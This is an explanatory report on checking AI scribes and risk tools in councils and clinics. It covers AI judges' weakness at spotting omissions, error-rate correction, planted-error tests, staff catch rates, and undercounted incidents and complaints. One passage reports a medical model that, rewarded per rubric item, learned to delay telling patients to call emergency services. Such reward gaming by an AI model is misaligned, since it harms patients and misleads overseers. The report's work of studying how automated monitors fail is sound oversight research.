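| Support only | Score, once | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
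| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The eight judges missed between 58% and 99% of the notes with an omission. The one that caught the most also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. None could reliably tell the two kinds of note apart while keeping false alarms to 10% or less.

These judges all used a GPT model set to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues tried two of the designs with a Gemini model, it was also much better at detecting additions than omissions. However, one of the Gemini judges flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and only 1% to 4% of clean ones, so the choice of model matters.

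DeLucia and colleagues independently found a similar result. Their AI judges had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66, at best slightly better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

This is probably because an omission gives the judge nothing to look up. If a draft says "father has stopped drinking", the judge can search the transcript for support. But when the draft leaves out a child's remark that she is afraid to go home, the judge has to work out everything the draft should contain and then notice that the remark is missing.

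Language models may also miss gaps because they process text by relating its parts to one another, and a gap has no text to relate to. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models did much better once researchers marked where text was missing. A council can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

Better instructions helped only a little. One judge's instructions included a line stating that omissions were not errors, and deleting it made no useful difference. When Fox and colleagues told the judge to report omissions, it flagged 26% of the notes that had one, up from 13%, but it still flagged 12% of clean notes. They also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, but the improvements disappeared on new consultations.

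### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. In their pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A third step checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

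The other method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, which the rewriting program had produced. It worked poorly until Fox and colleagues gave the model more room to reason. The model scores each note out of ten and flags any that score below ten. In the figures below, a note counts as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
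|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

If 300 of the council's 2,000 drafts had an omission and these rates held, the pipeline would flag 74 of the 300, along with 46 complete drafts. The single prompt would flag 111 of the 300, along with 105 complete drafts. The pipeline's flags are also easier to act on because each one identifies the missing fact, whereas a social worker given only a score of nine out of ten would have to reread the draft to find it.

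When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate checks also loses information, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average.

The pipeline is much worse at finding additions and alterations. It gave the flawed note a lower overall coverage score in only 66% of those pairs, compared with 94% for the best of the eight judges. A likely reason is that a fabricated sentence can leave all the listed facts in place. The single prompt does not have this weakness, but an organisation that used the pipeline would need a second judge to find fabrications.

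The pipeline checks notes in much the same way as the team built them, so there is a risk of circularity. A cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which suggests that the approach itself helps. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had produced each verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time, but this physician was one of the paper's authors.

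The results changed considerably on real scribe output. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44% respectively. The false alarm rates are upper limits, because the census used a strict standard and some of the "clean" notes probably had omissions too. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of the others. A council would have to set its own cut-off using its own drafts.

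Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but appeared elsewhere in it. Of the 57 such notes in the test, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the same proportion as for clean notes. If a child's fear of going home is missing from the section on her views but appears in the plan, a fact-by-fact check finds it there and passes the draft. Whether this counts as an omission depends on the definition, as with the penicillin allergy that appears only in the history. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

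### Correcting a judge's count

The share of drafts that a judge flags is not the error rate, because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct drafts. An organisation that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of drafts the judge flagged minus the share it would flag if all of them were correct. The denominator is the probability that the judge flags a draft with an error minus the probability that it flags one without.

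If the council's judge flags 8% of the 2,000 drafts and has a specificity of 95%, the true error rate depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts with an error | 65 | 80 |
| Flagged drafts without one | 95 | 80 |
| Errors the judge missed | 44 | 320 |
| **All drafts with an error** | **109 (5.5%)** | **400 (20%)** |

The judge flags 160 drafts in both cases, but the scribe is well within the council's 10% error limit in the first case and at twice that limit in the second.

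Sensitivity is hard to measure because errors are fairly rare. If reviewers label 200 random drafts and find 10 errors, of which the judge caught 6, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 31% to 83%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, even if the estimate of specificity is exactly right. Planting errors in drafts provides more cases, but Fox's results show that a judge can behave differently on real errors.

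The council also needs a separate sensitivity figure for each type of error. A judge that finds 80% of fabrications and 20% of omissions has an overall sensitivity of 50% when the two are equally common. If omissions become four times as common as fabrications, the overall figure falls to 32%, even though the judge has not changed.

The formula is unreliable when a judge is close to guessing. The last of the four judges in the table had a sensitivity to omissions of 8.3% and a specificity of 93.5%. If it flagged 7% of the council's drafts, the formula would estimate a true omission rate of 28%, but if it flagged 8%, the estimate would be 83%.

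### When the judge and the tool make the same mistakes

The Mayo Clinic's chatbot and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model wrongly treats a drug as safe to take before surgery, the chatbot may recommend it and the judge may approve the answer. Giving the judge approved guidance reduces this risk. According to the physicians' labels, the judge passed a wrong answer 35 times in 357, though not necessarily for this reason. Without those labels, the clinic would have known only that the chatbot and the judge agreed.

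Models may also favor their own writing, but Croxford and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it in their data. GPT-4o rated its own summaries lower than a model from another developer rated them.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test on a decision-support tool for children's medicine in which the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of judges did no better than the best single judge.

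Letting AI judges discuss a case can make their ratings worse. In one of Croxford's examples, a judge working alone gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation, the same as the physicians' median. A panel running on the same model gave it a 5 after discussion.

A judge from a different company is still a sensible choice. But the GPT and Gemini judges were both worse at finding omissions than additions, so a council that switched between them would still have much of the same weakness.

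### Judges in the live pathway

A council could use the judge not only to count errors but also to block drafts, select which ones a manager reads, or choose between versions of the scribe. In November 2026 Abou Mrad and colleagues argued that the judge then becomes part of the intervention it was built to measure. Its mistakes affect what happens to people, so agreement with clinicians is no longer enough, and someone has to test whether the service is better with the judge in place.

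Choosing between versions of a tool by a judge's scores can make the tool worse. Suppose one version of the scribe produces a fabrication in 6% of drafts and an omission in 10%. Another version writes shorter drafts, with a fabrication in 2% and an omission in 20%. No draft has both errors. A judge that catches 80% of fabrications and 10% of omissions, with no false alarms, will flag 5.8% of the first version's drafts and 3.6% of the second's. If the council picks the second version because it has fewer flags, the share of drafts with an error rises from 16% to 22%.

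Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. A medical model that earned points for each item on a rubric learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on criteria from physicians that the team had kept out of training. The study did not measure harm to patients.

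Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to compare each new version with the old one on cases not used in development, without knowing which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. Once a judge is in live use, they want clinicians to review samples of both the outputs it accepts and those it rejects.

The council needs to sample both the drafts the judge accepts and those it rejects. If the judge blocks the 160 flagged drafts, it accepts the other 1,840. In a random sample of 100 accepted drafts, reviewers would find about 2 errors if the judge's sensitivity was 60%, and about 17 if it was 20%. A sample of the rejected drafts would show how many correct drafts the judge blocks. Here, at least half of the rejected drafts are correct, so staff would have to write those notes themselves unnecessarily.

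The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Their article presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their requirements are practical. The reason for sampling accepted drafts applies to any automated check and doesn't depend on such a test.

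### Local Transcribe

The UK government plans to use automated checks in an AI scribe for English councils. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building the tool, Local Transcribe, with five councils, starting with housing officers. It is based on Minute, a government tool piloted by 22 councils. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (July 2026) promises continuous automated evaluation of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias across protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability. The ministry wants to "move away from periodic manual reviews", although officers will still review every draft before it enters a case record.

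MHCLG did not explain how the evaluation would work or whether it would use AI judges. Any method will need to be calibrated against human labels. Checking transcription requires recordings that people have transcribed correctly, and checking summaries requires drafts in which people have looked for omissions. If the ministry stops manual reviews altogether, it will have no fresh labels for testing whether the automated checks still work.

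A shared service has an advantage in checking for bias. Comparing two groups can take almost 700 drafts from each group, and a single council may not have that many for a small group. Councils that pool their results could reach that number much sooner.

The ministry planned an early launch with a few councils before the end of 2026 and hoped to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. In late November, MHCLG's *Use AI to improve local services* still described the tool as being built, and MHCLG's *Local AI* blog had no evaluation results. For the early launch, the ministry has named two measures, the time officers spend on case notes and the size of their backlogs, so the first results may show more about time saved than about errors.

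## Staff corrections and incident reports

Social workers were present for the conversations, so they can spot transcription errors that an AI judge would miss. The council expects them to read all 2,000 drafts a month before filing them, so their corrections and reports could cover twenty times as many drafts as the reviewers' monthly sample. Collecting this information takes little extra work because staff produce most of it while doing their jobs, but it includes only the errors they notice.

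### What an edit records

Software can compare each AI draft with the note that staff file and count the words that changed. In the Californian scribe pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Much of this editing was probably unrelated to errors. Physicians in the same pilot edited about 85% of notes but had some concern about only 32% of the notes they rated. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited more than half of all notes without having a concern about them, presumably to suit their own style.

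The number of words changed is also a poor guide to how much a correction matters. If a 500-word draft attributes an uncle's drinking to the father, the social worker can fix it by changing one word. Another social worker might reword three paragraphs without correcting any factual errors. To learn about errors, the council has to sort a sample of edits into factual corrections and everything else, using the same definition of an error as its reviewers.

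Figures for how often staff use a draft have a similar problem. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. In most of those, they kept no more than a tenth of the suggested text. A hospital could report a usage rate of 58%, or 25% if it counted only replies that kept more than a tenth of the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system, where 75 staff used 19.4% of drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, so some drafts may have gone unused because the message needed no answer, not because the draft was poor.

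### Why fewer corrections can mean more errors

Even a perfect count of factual corrections does not give the error rate. It also depends on the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that staff find and correct before they use the output. If e is the error rate and c is the catch rate:

> share of outputs that staff correct = e × c
>
> share of outputs with an error left in = e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to the council's 2,000 monthly drafts, assuming no more than one error in each.

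| | Error rate | Catch rate | Drafts corrected | Errors left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 80% | 160 (8%) | 40 (2%) |
| Same scribe, less careful checking | 10% | 40% | 80 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Better scribe, same checking | 5% | 80% | 80 (4%) | 20 (1%) |
| Worse scribe, less careful checking | 20% | 40% | 160 (8%) | 240 (12%) |

Corrections could fall from 160 to 80 because the scribe has improved, which would halve the number of errors entering the record, or because staff have become less careful, which would triple it. In the last row, staff make as many corrections as in the first month, but six times as many errors enter the record.

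The catch rate can fall even if staff remain just as good at spotting errors. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article on trainee doctors' use of scribes, points out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. If social workers find 80% of the errors in the drafts they read, but read only half of the drafts, the catch rate is 40%.

System logs can reveal some skipped reviews, such as when someone approves an 800-word draft ten seconds after opening it. According to Medical Economics (2026), the American health system UC Davis tracks the share of notes that physicians edit and treats it as a warning sign when a physician stops editing altogether. That is a good reason to compare a few of the physician's notes with the recordings. Setting a minimum edit rate would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by making trivial changes.

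### How many errors reviewers catch

*From authoring to editing* notes that studies of scribes in everyday use have focused on documentation time and clinicians' workload, and haven't measured whether clinicians catch errors. Most of the evidence on how often clinicians catch them therefore comes from experiments.

Fox and colleagues collected the published figures to compare with their AI judges. In a second study by Biro and colleagues, from 2025, physicians reviewed notes with planted errors without seeing the source document, and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Clinicians in a 2026 study who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found 42% to 92% of the words missing from reports, with a mean of 61.8%, but a missing word is easier to spot because the sentence often reads oddly without it.

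If the council's staff caught 30% of errors, 140 of 200 faulty drafts a month would go into the record uncorrected. Staff might do better than the physicians in Biro's second study, because they attended the meetings and can compare the draft with what they remember. They might also do worse, because a social worker with five drafts to file before going home has more reason to rush than someone in an experiment.

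*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) includes a test with errors that the AI made itself. Six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and every physician except the least experienced removed it. For each omission, the researchers checked the notes that the physicians had written without AI. In 21 of these 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. The researchers reasonably concluded that the missing items were probably not very important. The result also suggests that review has limits, since physicians are unlikely to notice that the AI has left out something they would not have written down themselves.

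Inexperienced staff also did worst in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

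Reviewers have done much better with older technology. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on scribes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers corrected about 88% of the faulty ones. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's fabrications usually read as well as the rest of the note. *Augmentation or erosion* says fluent text plausibly makes people more likely to accept errors, but it found no study that tested this directly.

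The evidence on omissions is mixed. *For the record* suggests that they may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot, as they are for AI judges. But the physicians in Biro's second study rarely caught errors of any kind, and they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### Planting known errors

The council can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. Reviewers first correct a batch of drafts against the recordings, then alter some of them, for instance by deleting a child's remark, swapping two relatives or adding a support plan that nobody discussed. Social workers review the whole batch in the usual way without knowing which drafts contain a planted error. If they correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%. The unaltered drafts show how often staff change something that was right.

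Detecting a large drop in the catch rate takes few planted errors. By the formula for comparing two groups, a drop from 80% to 40% takes about 20 planted errors in each period to detect, while a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290.

The choice of drafts affects the result. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. A scribe and a social worker may both struggle when several people talk at once. Suppose half of the council's 2,000 meetings are calm and half are chaotic:

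| | Calm meetings | Chaotic meetings | All meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| Errors that staff correct | 16 | 72 | 88 |

If reviewers planted equal numbers of errors in drafts from each kind of meeting, they would measure a catch rate of 60%. The true rate is 44% because nine-tenths of the scribe's errors occur in the kind of meeting where staff are worst at catching them. Planted errors should therefore resemble real ones in type and in how they are distributed across the kinds of meeting.

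A planted error must never reach a real case file. Using copies of old cases is safest, but staff will have forgotten much of what people said, so the test will probably underestimate how many errors they catch in normal work. Planting errors in new drafts is more realistic, but the software has to hold each note back until someone has removed the error. If that safeguard failed once, the council would have put a false statement about a family on file. The council should also tell staff that it runs such tests, although they may then check more carefully than usual. Planting errors often increases this effect, because people who keep finding mistakes start to look for them.

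Reviewers can also measure the catch rate without planting errors, by comparing the recording, the AI's draft and the filed note for each meeting in their monthly sample. This uses real errors and also reveals any that staff introduced while editing. But 100 drafts might contain only 10 errors. If staff had corrected 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be 49% to 94%, so the council would have to combine several months of samples to get a more precise estimate.

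Once the council knows its catch rate, it can estimate the error rate from the corrections. If staff make factual corrections to 4% of drafts and catch 40% of errors, the scribe makes errors in about 10% of drafts. But if the 40% comes from a test in which staff caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the error rate could be from about 7% to 18%.

### Overrides at a child protection hotline

Staff cannot edit a risk score, but they can override it by making a different decision from the one it recommends. More overrides could mean that the score has got worse or that staff trust it less. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a fault in Allegheny County's screening tool to study how staff respond to wrong scores.

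After the county launched the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed scores that were too high or too low for some calls. The researchers compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown. They studied 10,946 referrals from the launch to the end of 2017, and 12,680 from the 19 months before the launch.

Call workers took notice of the tool. Its highest-risk flag meant that a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. The share of referrals that workers sent for investigation rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have had this flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the others.

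Workers did not follow wrong scores blindly. Fogliato and colleagues used a statistical model to compare referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the call worker. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was right. The odds would have been lower if workers had just followed the displayed score. When the score was too high, the odds were about 1.2 times as high, which suggests slight over-reliance. A missing high-risk flag also lowered the odds by about a fifth.

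The main weakness of the study is that the fault did not affect referrals at random. Referrals with scores that were too low may have been more serious than their correct scores indicated, in which case workers would have investigated more of them anyway. Once investigated, these families were considerably more likely than others with the same correct score to receive services or have an old case reopened. This is consistent with that explanation, but also with workers being good at picking out the families who needed help.

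The call workers had a good chance of spotting a wrong score because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. If the score was low because the tool had missed a family's history, they could see that history in the records. A social worker reviewing an AI scribe's draft usually has only memory and perhaps some handwritten notes to check it against.

An agency can learn more from overrides if it records why staff made them. A note such as "The score ignores last year's court case" points to missing data, while "I know this family" doesn't show whether the score was wrong. A sudden rise in overrides of low scores is also a good reason to check whether the tool is receiving all its data.

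### Asking doctors how often they see errors

*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs in August 2025, included 141 respondents who used an AI scribe. About a third of them (32%) said errors occurred often or always, and 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. Just over half thought the errors were insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Although 57% corrected errors often or almost always, 80% said the scribe reduced their documentation time. The researchers suggest that correcting a structured draft is quicker than writing a note from scratch.

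Most of these figures are percentages of doctors, not of notes, so if 14% of doctors report serious errors, the share of notes with a serious error could be much lower or higher.

The doctors could also report only the errors they had noticed. Suppose one GP's scribe makes errors in 10% of notes and the GP catches all of them. Another GP's scribe makes errors in 30% of notes, and the GP catches a third of them. Both would accurately report finding errors in 10% of notes, but uncorrected errors would remain in 20% of the second GP's notes.

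The respondents were early adopters, so they may also have been unusually positive about the technology. GPs in general may have less time or support for checking. Because 86% of the respondents used Heidi Health, the results may not apply to other scribes.

Staff surveys are more useful for showing where to look for errors. Some of the GPs said that errors were more common in meetings with several people, with complicated histories and in other languages. In addition, 21% said that errors were more common with patients who had a speech impairment, and 13% said the same of cognitive impairment. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey reported fabrications, including drug allergies, weights and living arrangements that nobody had discussed. Reviewers could check these kinds of appointments and details first.

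### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, looked at how social workers use AI transcription tools, including scribes. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The institute's project page, *Transcribing trust*, was written before the results and lists questions about why councils adopt these tools, how social workers use them and how councils measure success. The institute published its findings in February 2026.

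Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, though to varying degrees. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) mentions less time on administration, better relationships with clients and a better work-life balance. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, writes that social workers spend only around 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, and that many said the tools freed up time for this work. Most felt they could decide how to use the time they saved, but one team leader thought this might change if managers introduced larger caseloads or quicker appointments.

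Staff used the tools in widely different ways. Some recorded internal meetings, some dictated notes while travelling between appointments, and some chose not to use AI with certain families. Some wanted only a transcript, while others also used the summaries.

Social workers accepted full responsibility for the output but disagreed about how reliable it was and how much oversight it needed. Some spent a few minutes checking it and others hours. This affects any estimate of time saved. If a social worker saves three hours a week on writing but spends an extra 20 minutes checking each of five drafts, more than half of the saving is gone. Parker wants councils to protect time for checking rather than count it as an efficiency and fill it with other work.

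The social workers described errors ranging from gibberish around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that such reports appeared in official records, but Parker, whose organisation carried out the interviews, describes them as serious inaccuracies that social workers had caught. The difference matters for monitoring because a false report deleted from a draft is evidence that review can work, while another professional may act on one left in the file years later. Parker also warns that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder to spot than a plainly false statement.

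Parker says councils' own evaluations focus on efficiency partly because a lack of resources encourages councils to move quickly and run light-touch pilots. Councils also have no detailed information on how tools compare for accuracy or bias.

Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* lists the institute's recommendations. Besides its call for councils to define the outcomes they expect from a tool, they are:

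- The government should require councils to record their use of these tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, its scheme for publishing information about algorithms in the public sector.
- Regulators and councils should help produce guidance on using the tools in statutory processes and formal proceedings, with clear lines of accountability.
- Regulators and professional bodies should revise their ethical rules, with advice from a board of people who have used care.
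- The government should extend its pilots to more places and services, and set up a What Works Centre to gather the evidence.
- Researchers, policymakers and community groups should study the wider effects together.

Interviews cannot show how common the errors are. If the 39 interviewees each recorded 20 meetings a month for six months, they would have recorded 4,680 meetings. If one of them described a false report of suicidal thoughts, that might have been the only one, or there might have been 30 more that nobody noticed. The researchers could not have known which, because they did not compare a random sample of drafts with recordings. Parker acknowledges that the sample was small and that drafts may turn out to be at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes.

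Interviews can reveal problems that a count would miss. Few councils would have thought to look for false reports of suicidal thoughts, and a monthly error rate would not show that one social worker spends three minutes checking a draft while another spends two hours. A council can use these findings to decide which errors to plant and whose drafts to sample.

### Why incident reports undercount

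An incident report is a staff member's account of something that went wrong or nearly did. To report an AI error, staff have to notice it, connect it with the AI, decide that it is worth reporting and feel safe enough to report it, and some errors go unreported at each step.

Suppose 120 errors a month get past the council's social workers and into the record. The proportions in this example are invented.

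| Step | Share that continue | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | | 120 |
| A member of staff later notices the error | 1 in 4 | 30 |
| They realise that it came from the scribe | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| They think it is worth reporting | 2 in 5 | 6 |
| They feel safe to report it and do so | 1 in 2 | 3 |

The council receives three reports for 120 errors. Even if the scribe's accuracy stays the same, the council will get six reports if it persuades everyone who reaches the last step to report, or one or two if staff become half as likely to notice errors.

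A colleague who opens the file later may not notice an error, because they were usually not at the meeting and have no reason to doubt a plausible sentence. The client might recognise the error, but only if they see the record.

Errors can be hard to trace to an AI tool. An AI-drafted note is filed under the social worker's name, so someone who finds a mistake in it may assume that the social worker made it, unless the council keeps the original draft. Errors in risk scores are even harder to trace, because a wrong score may be only one of several reasons for a bad decision.

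Staff have to decide whether an error is worth reporting. A social worker can correct the name of a school in five seconds but might need ten minutes to fill in a form about it, so most will just correct it. Each decision is sensible, but if 50 people make the same correction without reporting it, nobody learns that the AI scribe has a problem with school names.

Staff may not feel safe reporting AI errors. Social workers are responsible for whatever they file, so reporting an AI error in a filed record means admitting that they missed it. Parker mentions that they could face professional repercussions. A GP who uses an AI scribe without telling the practice has a further reason not to report an error, because the report would reveal that use.

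A low number of reports is weak evidence that a tool is safe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians. According to 24x7, the physicians said that notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, but the trial recorded only one patient safety event, which was mild. That count is consistent with the physicians having corrected nearly all the inaccuracies in time, but also with some inaccuracies having had consequences that nobody connected with the scribe.

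### ECRI's survey and reporting route

Even people whose job is patient safety may not know whether AI has made mistakes in their organisation. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. It asked whether, in the past year, they had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
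|---|---|
| Yes | 31% |
| No | 34% |
| Unsure | 35% |

If everyone who was unsure had encountered such an output, the share would be 66%, more than twice the reported figure. Nine percent of respondents, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. As with the GP survey, these are shares of people, not outputs, so a respondent who saw one bad output counts the same as one who saw a hundred.

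ECRI says American healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It has therefore added AI error reporting to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Health workers can report a suspected error even if they caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who submitted it. If it identifies a safety risk, it can warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

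This could help at two of the steps where reports drop out. Staff who fear their employer's reaction may prefer a confidential outside service, and those unsure whether the AI caused the error can leave that question to ECRI's engineers. A national service can also spot a pattern that no single hospital could see, such as twenty hospitals each reporting one wrong dose from the same scribe.

But ECRI will still not be able to calculate an error rate from the reports, because it will not know how many outputs the tools produced or what share of errors people reported. A hospital or council can estimate that share by comparing its reports with a random sample. If sampling suggests that 120 errors a month enter a council's records and staff report three, the reporting rate is 2.5%. If reports then rise to 12 a month while the sampled error rate stays the same, staff are reporting more of the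 errors. A manager with a target for fewer incidents would wrongly treat this as a failure.

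## Feedback, complaints and appeals from patients and clients

Patients and clients know whether the record matches what they said and meant, and what happened to them afterwards. If a doctor examines a patient in silence, the patient can confirm the examination described in the note, even though staff can't check it against the recording. Clients can also report that a referral didn't lead to an appointment, which the staff who sent it may otherwise never learn.

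*AI in NHS care* reviews feedback about AI that Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, received in 2025. One patient had to book GP appointments through an AI receptionist on WhatsApp. None of its options matched what the patient needed, and it closed the request "as actioned". A surgery that measured success by closed requests would have counted this one. Another patient asked to change a drug because of its side effects and received a prescription for the same drug.

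### Errors that patients caught

Healthwatch England began studying AI scribes after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Its study, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, combines a nationally representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults from April 2026 with 44 accounts from people who chose to answer a separate survey.

One of the 44 recognised a wrong diagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected the summary but called the mistake a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that did not reflect what they had meant to say.

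The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives more of the watchdog's examples. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and a fourth recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

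These stories show that such errors reach patients, but not how often. Nobody knows how many correct summaries the same scribes produced, or how many patients had a wrong one and did not write in. One of the 44 said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

Patients also found serious errors in their notes before AI scribes existed. In *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (2023), a patient described a note that wrongly said they had been suicidal for years. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read their notes in 2016 or 2017. About 21% had at some point found what they thought was a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious.

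The YouGov poll measured opinions, not accuracy. For example, 69% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the content. Its most useful finding for monitoring is that nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably had no scribe at their appointment, but the others would have no reason to mention AI in a complaint about a wrong diagnosis. Searching complaints for the word "AI" will therefore miss some relevant ones, so an organisation needs to check whether a tool drafted the text for every complaint about a record.

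### From an error to a complaint

To report an error in a summary, a client has to read the summary, notice the error and decide to say something. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Share that continue | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Summary contains an error | | 200 |
| The client reads it | 30% | 60 |
| The client notices the error | 50% | 30 |
| The client reports it | 10% | 3 |

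The organisation receives three complaints for 200 faulty summaries, or about one for every 67. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance. If the average is three a month, six or more will arrive in about one month in twelve even if nothing has changed.

The chain can break at different steps for different people. The next table, also illustrative, shows what happens to 1,000 faulty summaries in each of five groups when one step is changed at a time.

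| Group | Read the summary | Notice the error | Report it | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most clients | 30% | 50% | 10% | 15 |
| Clients without online access to their records | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Clients reading in a second language | 30% | 30% | 10% | 9 |
| Clients whose disability makes the complaints line hard to use | 30% | 50% | 4% | 6 |
| Parents afraid of losing a child | 30% | 50% | 2% | 3 |

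Frightened parents would complain as often as most clients only if the scribe made five times as many errors for them. A manager who compared only the complaints would mistakenly conclude that the scribe worked best for these parents. One person may also belong to several of these groups. A frightened parent who is also reading in a second language would have a 0.18% chance of reporting a given error, so 1,000 faulty summaries would produce about two complaints.

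Research on patients who read their own records suggests that these differences are real, though it does not provide figures for each step. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 26% of people with a master's degree or doctorate had found a mistake, compared with 12% of people with no education beyond high school. The figures were 31% for people who worked in healthcare and 19% for others. It seems unlikely that doctors make twice as many mistakes in the notes of people with graduate degrees, although they may make more in some people's notes than in others'. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were also 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake, after adjustment for factors such as education, health and the number of notes they had read.

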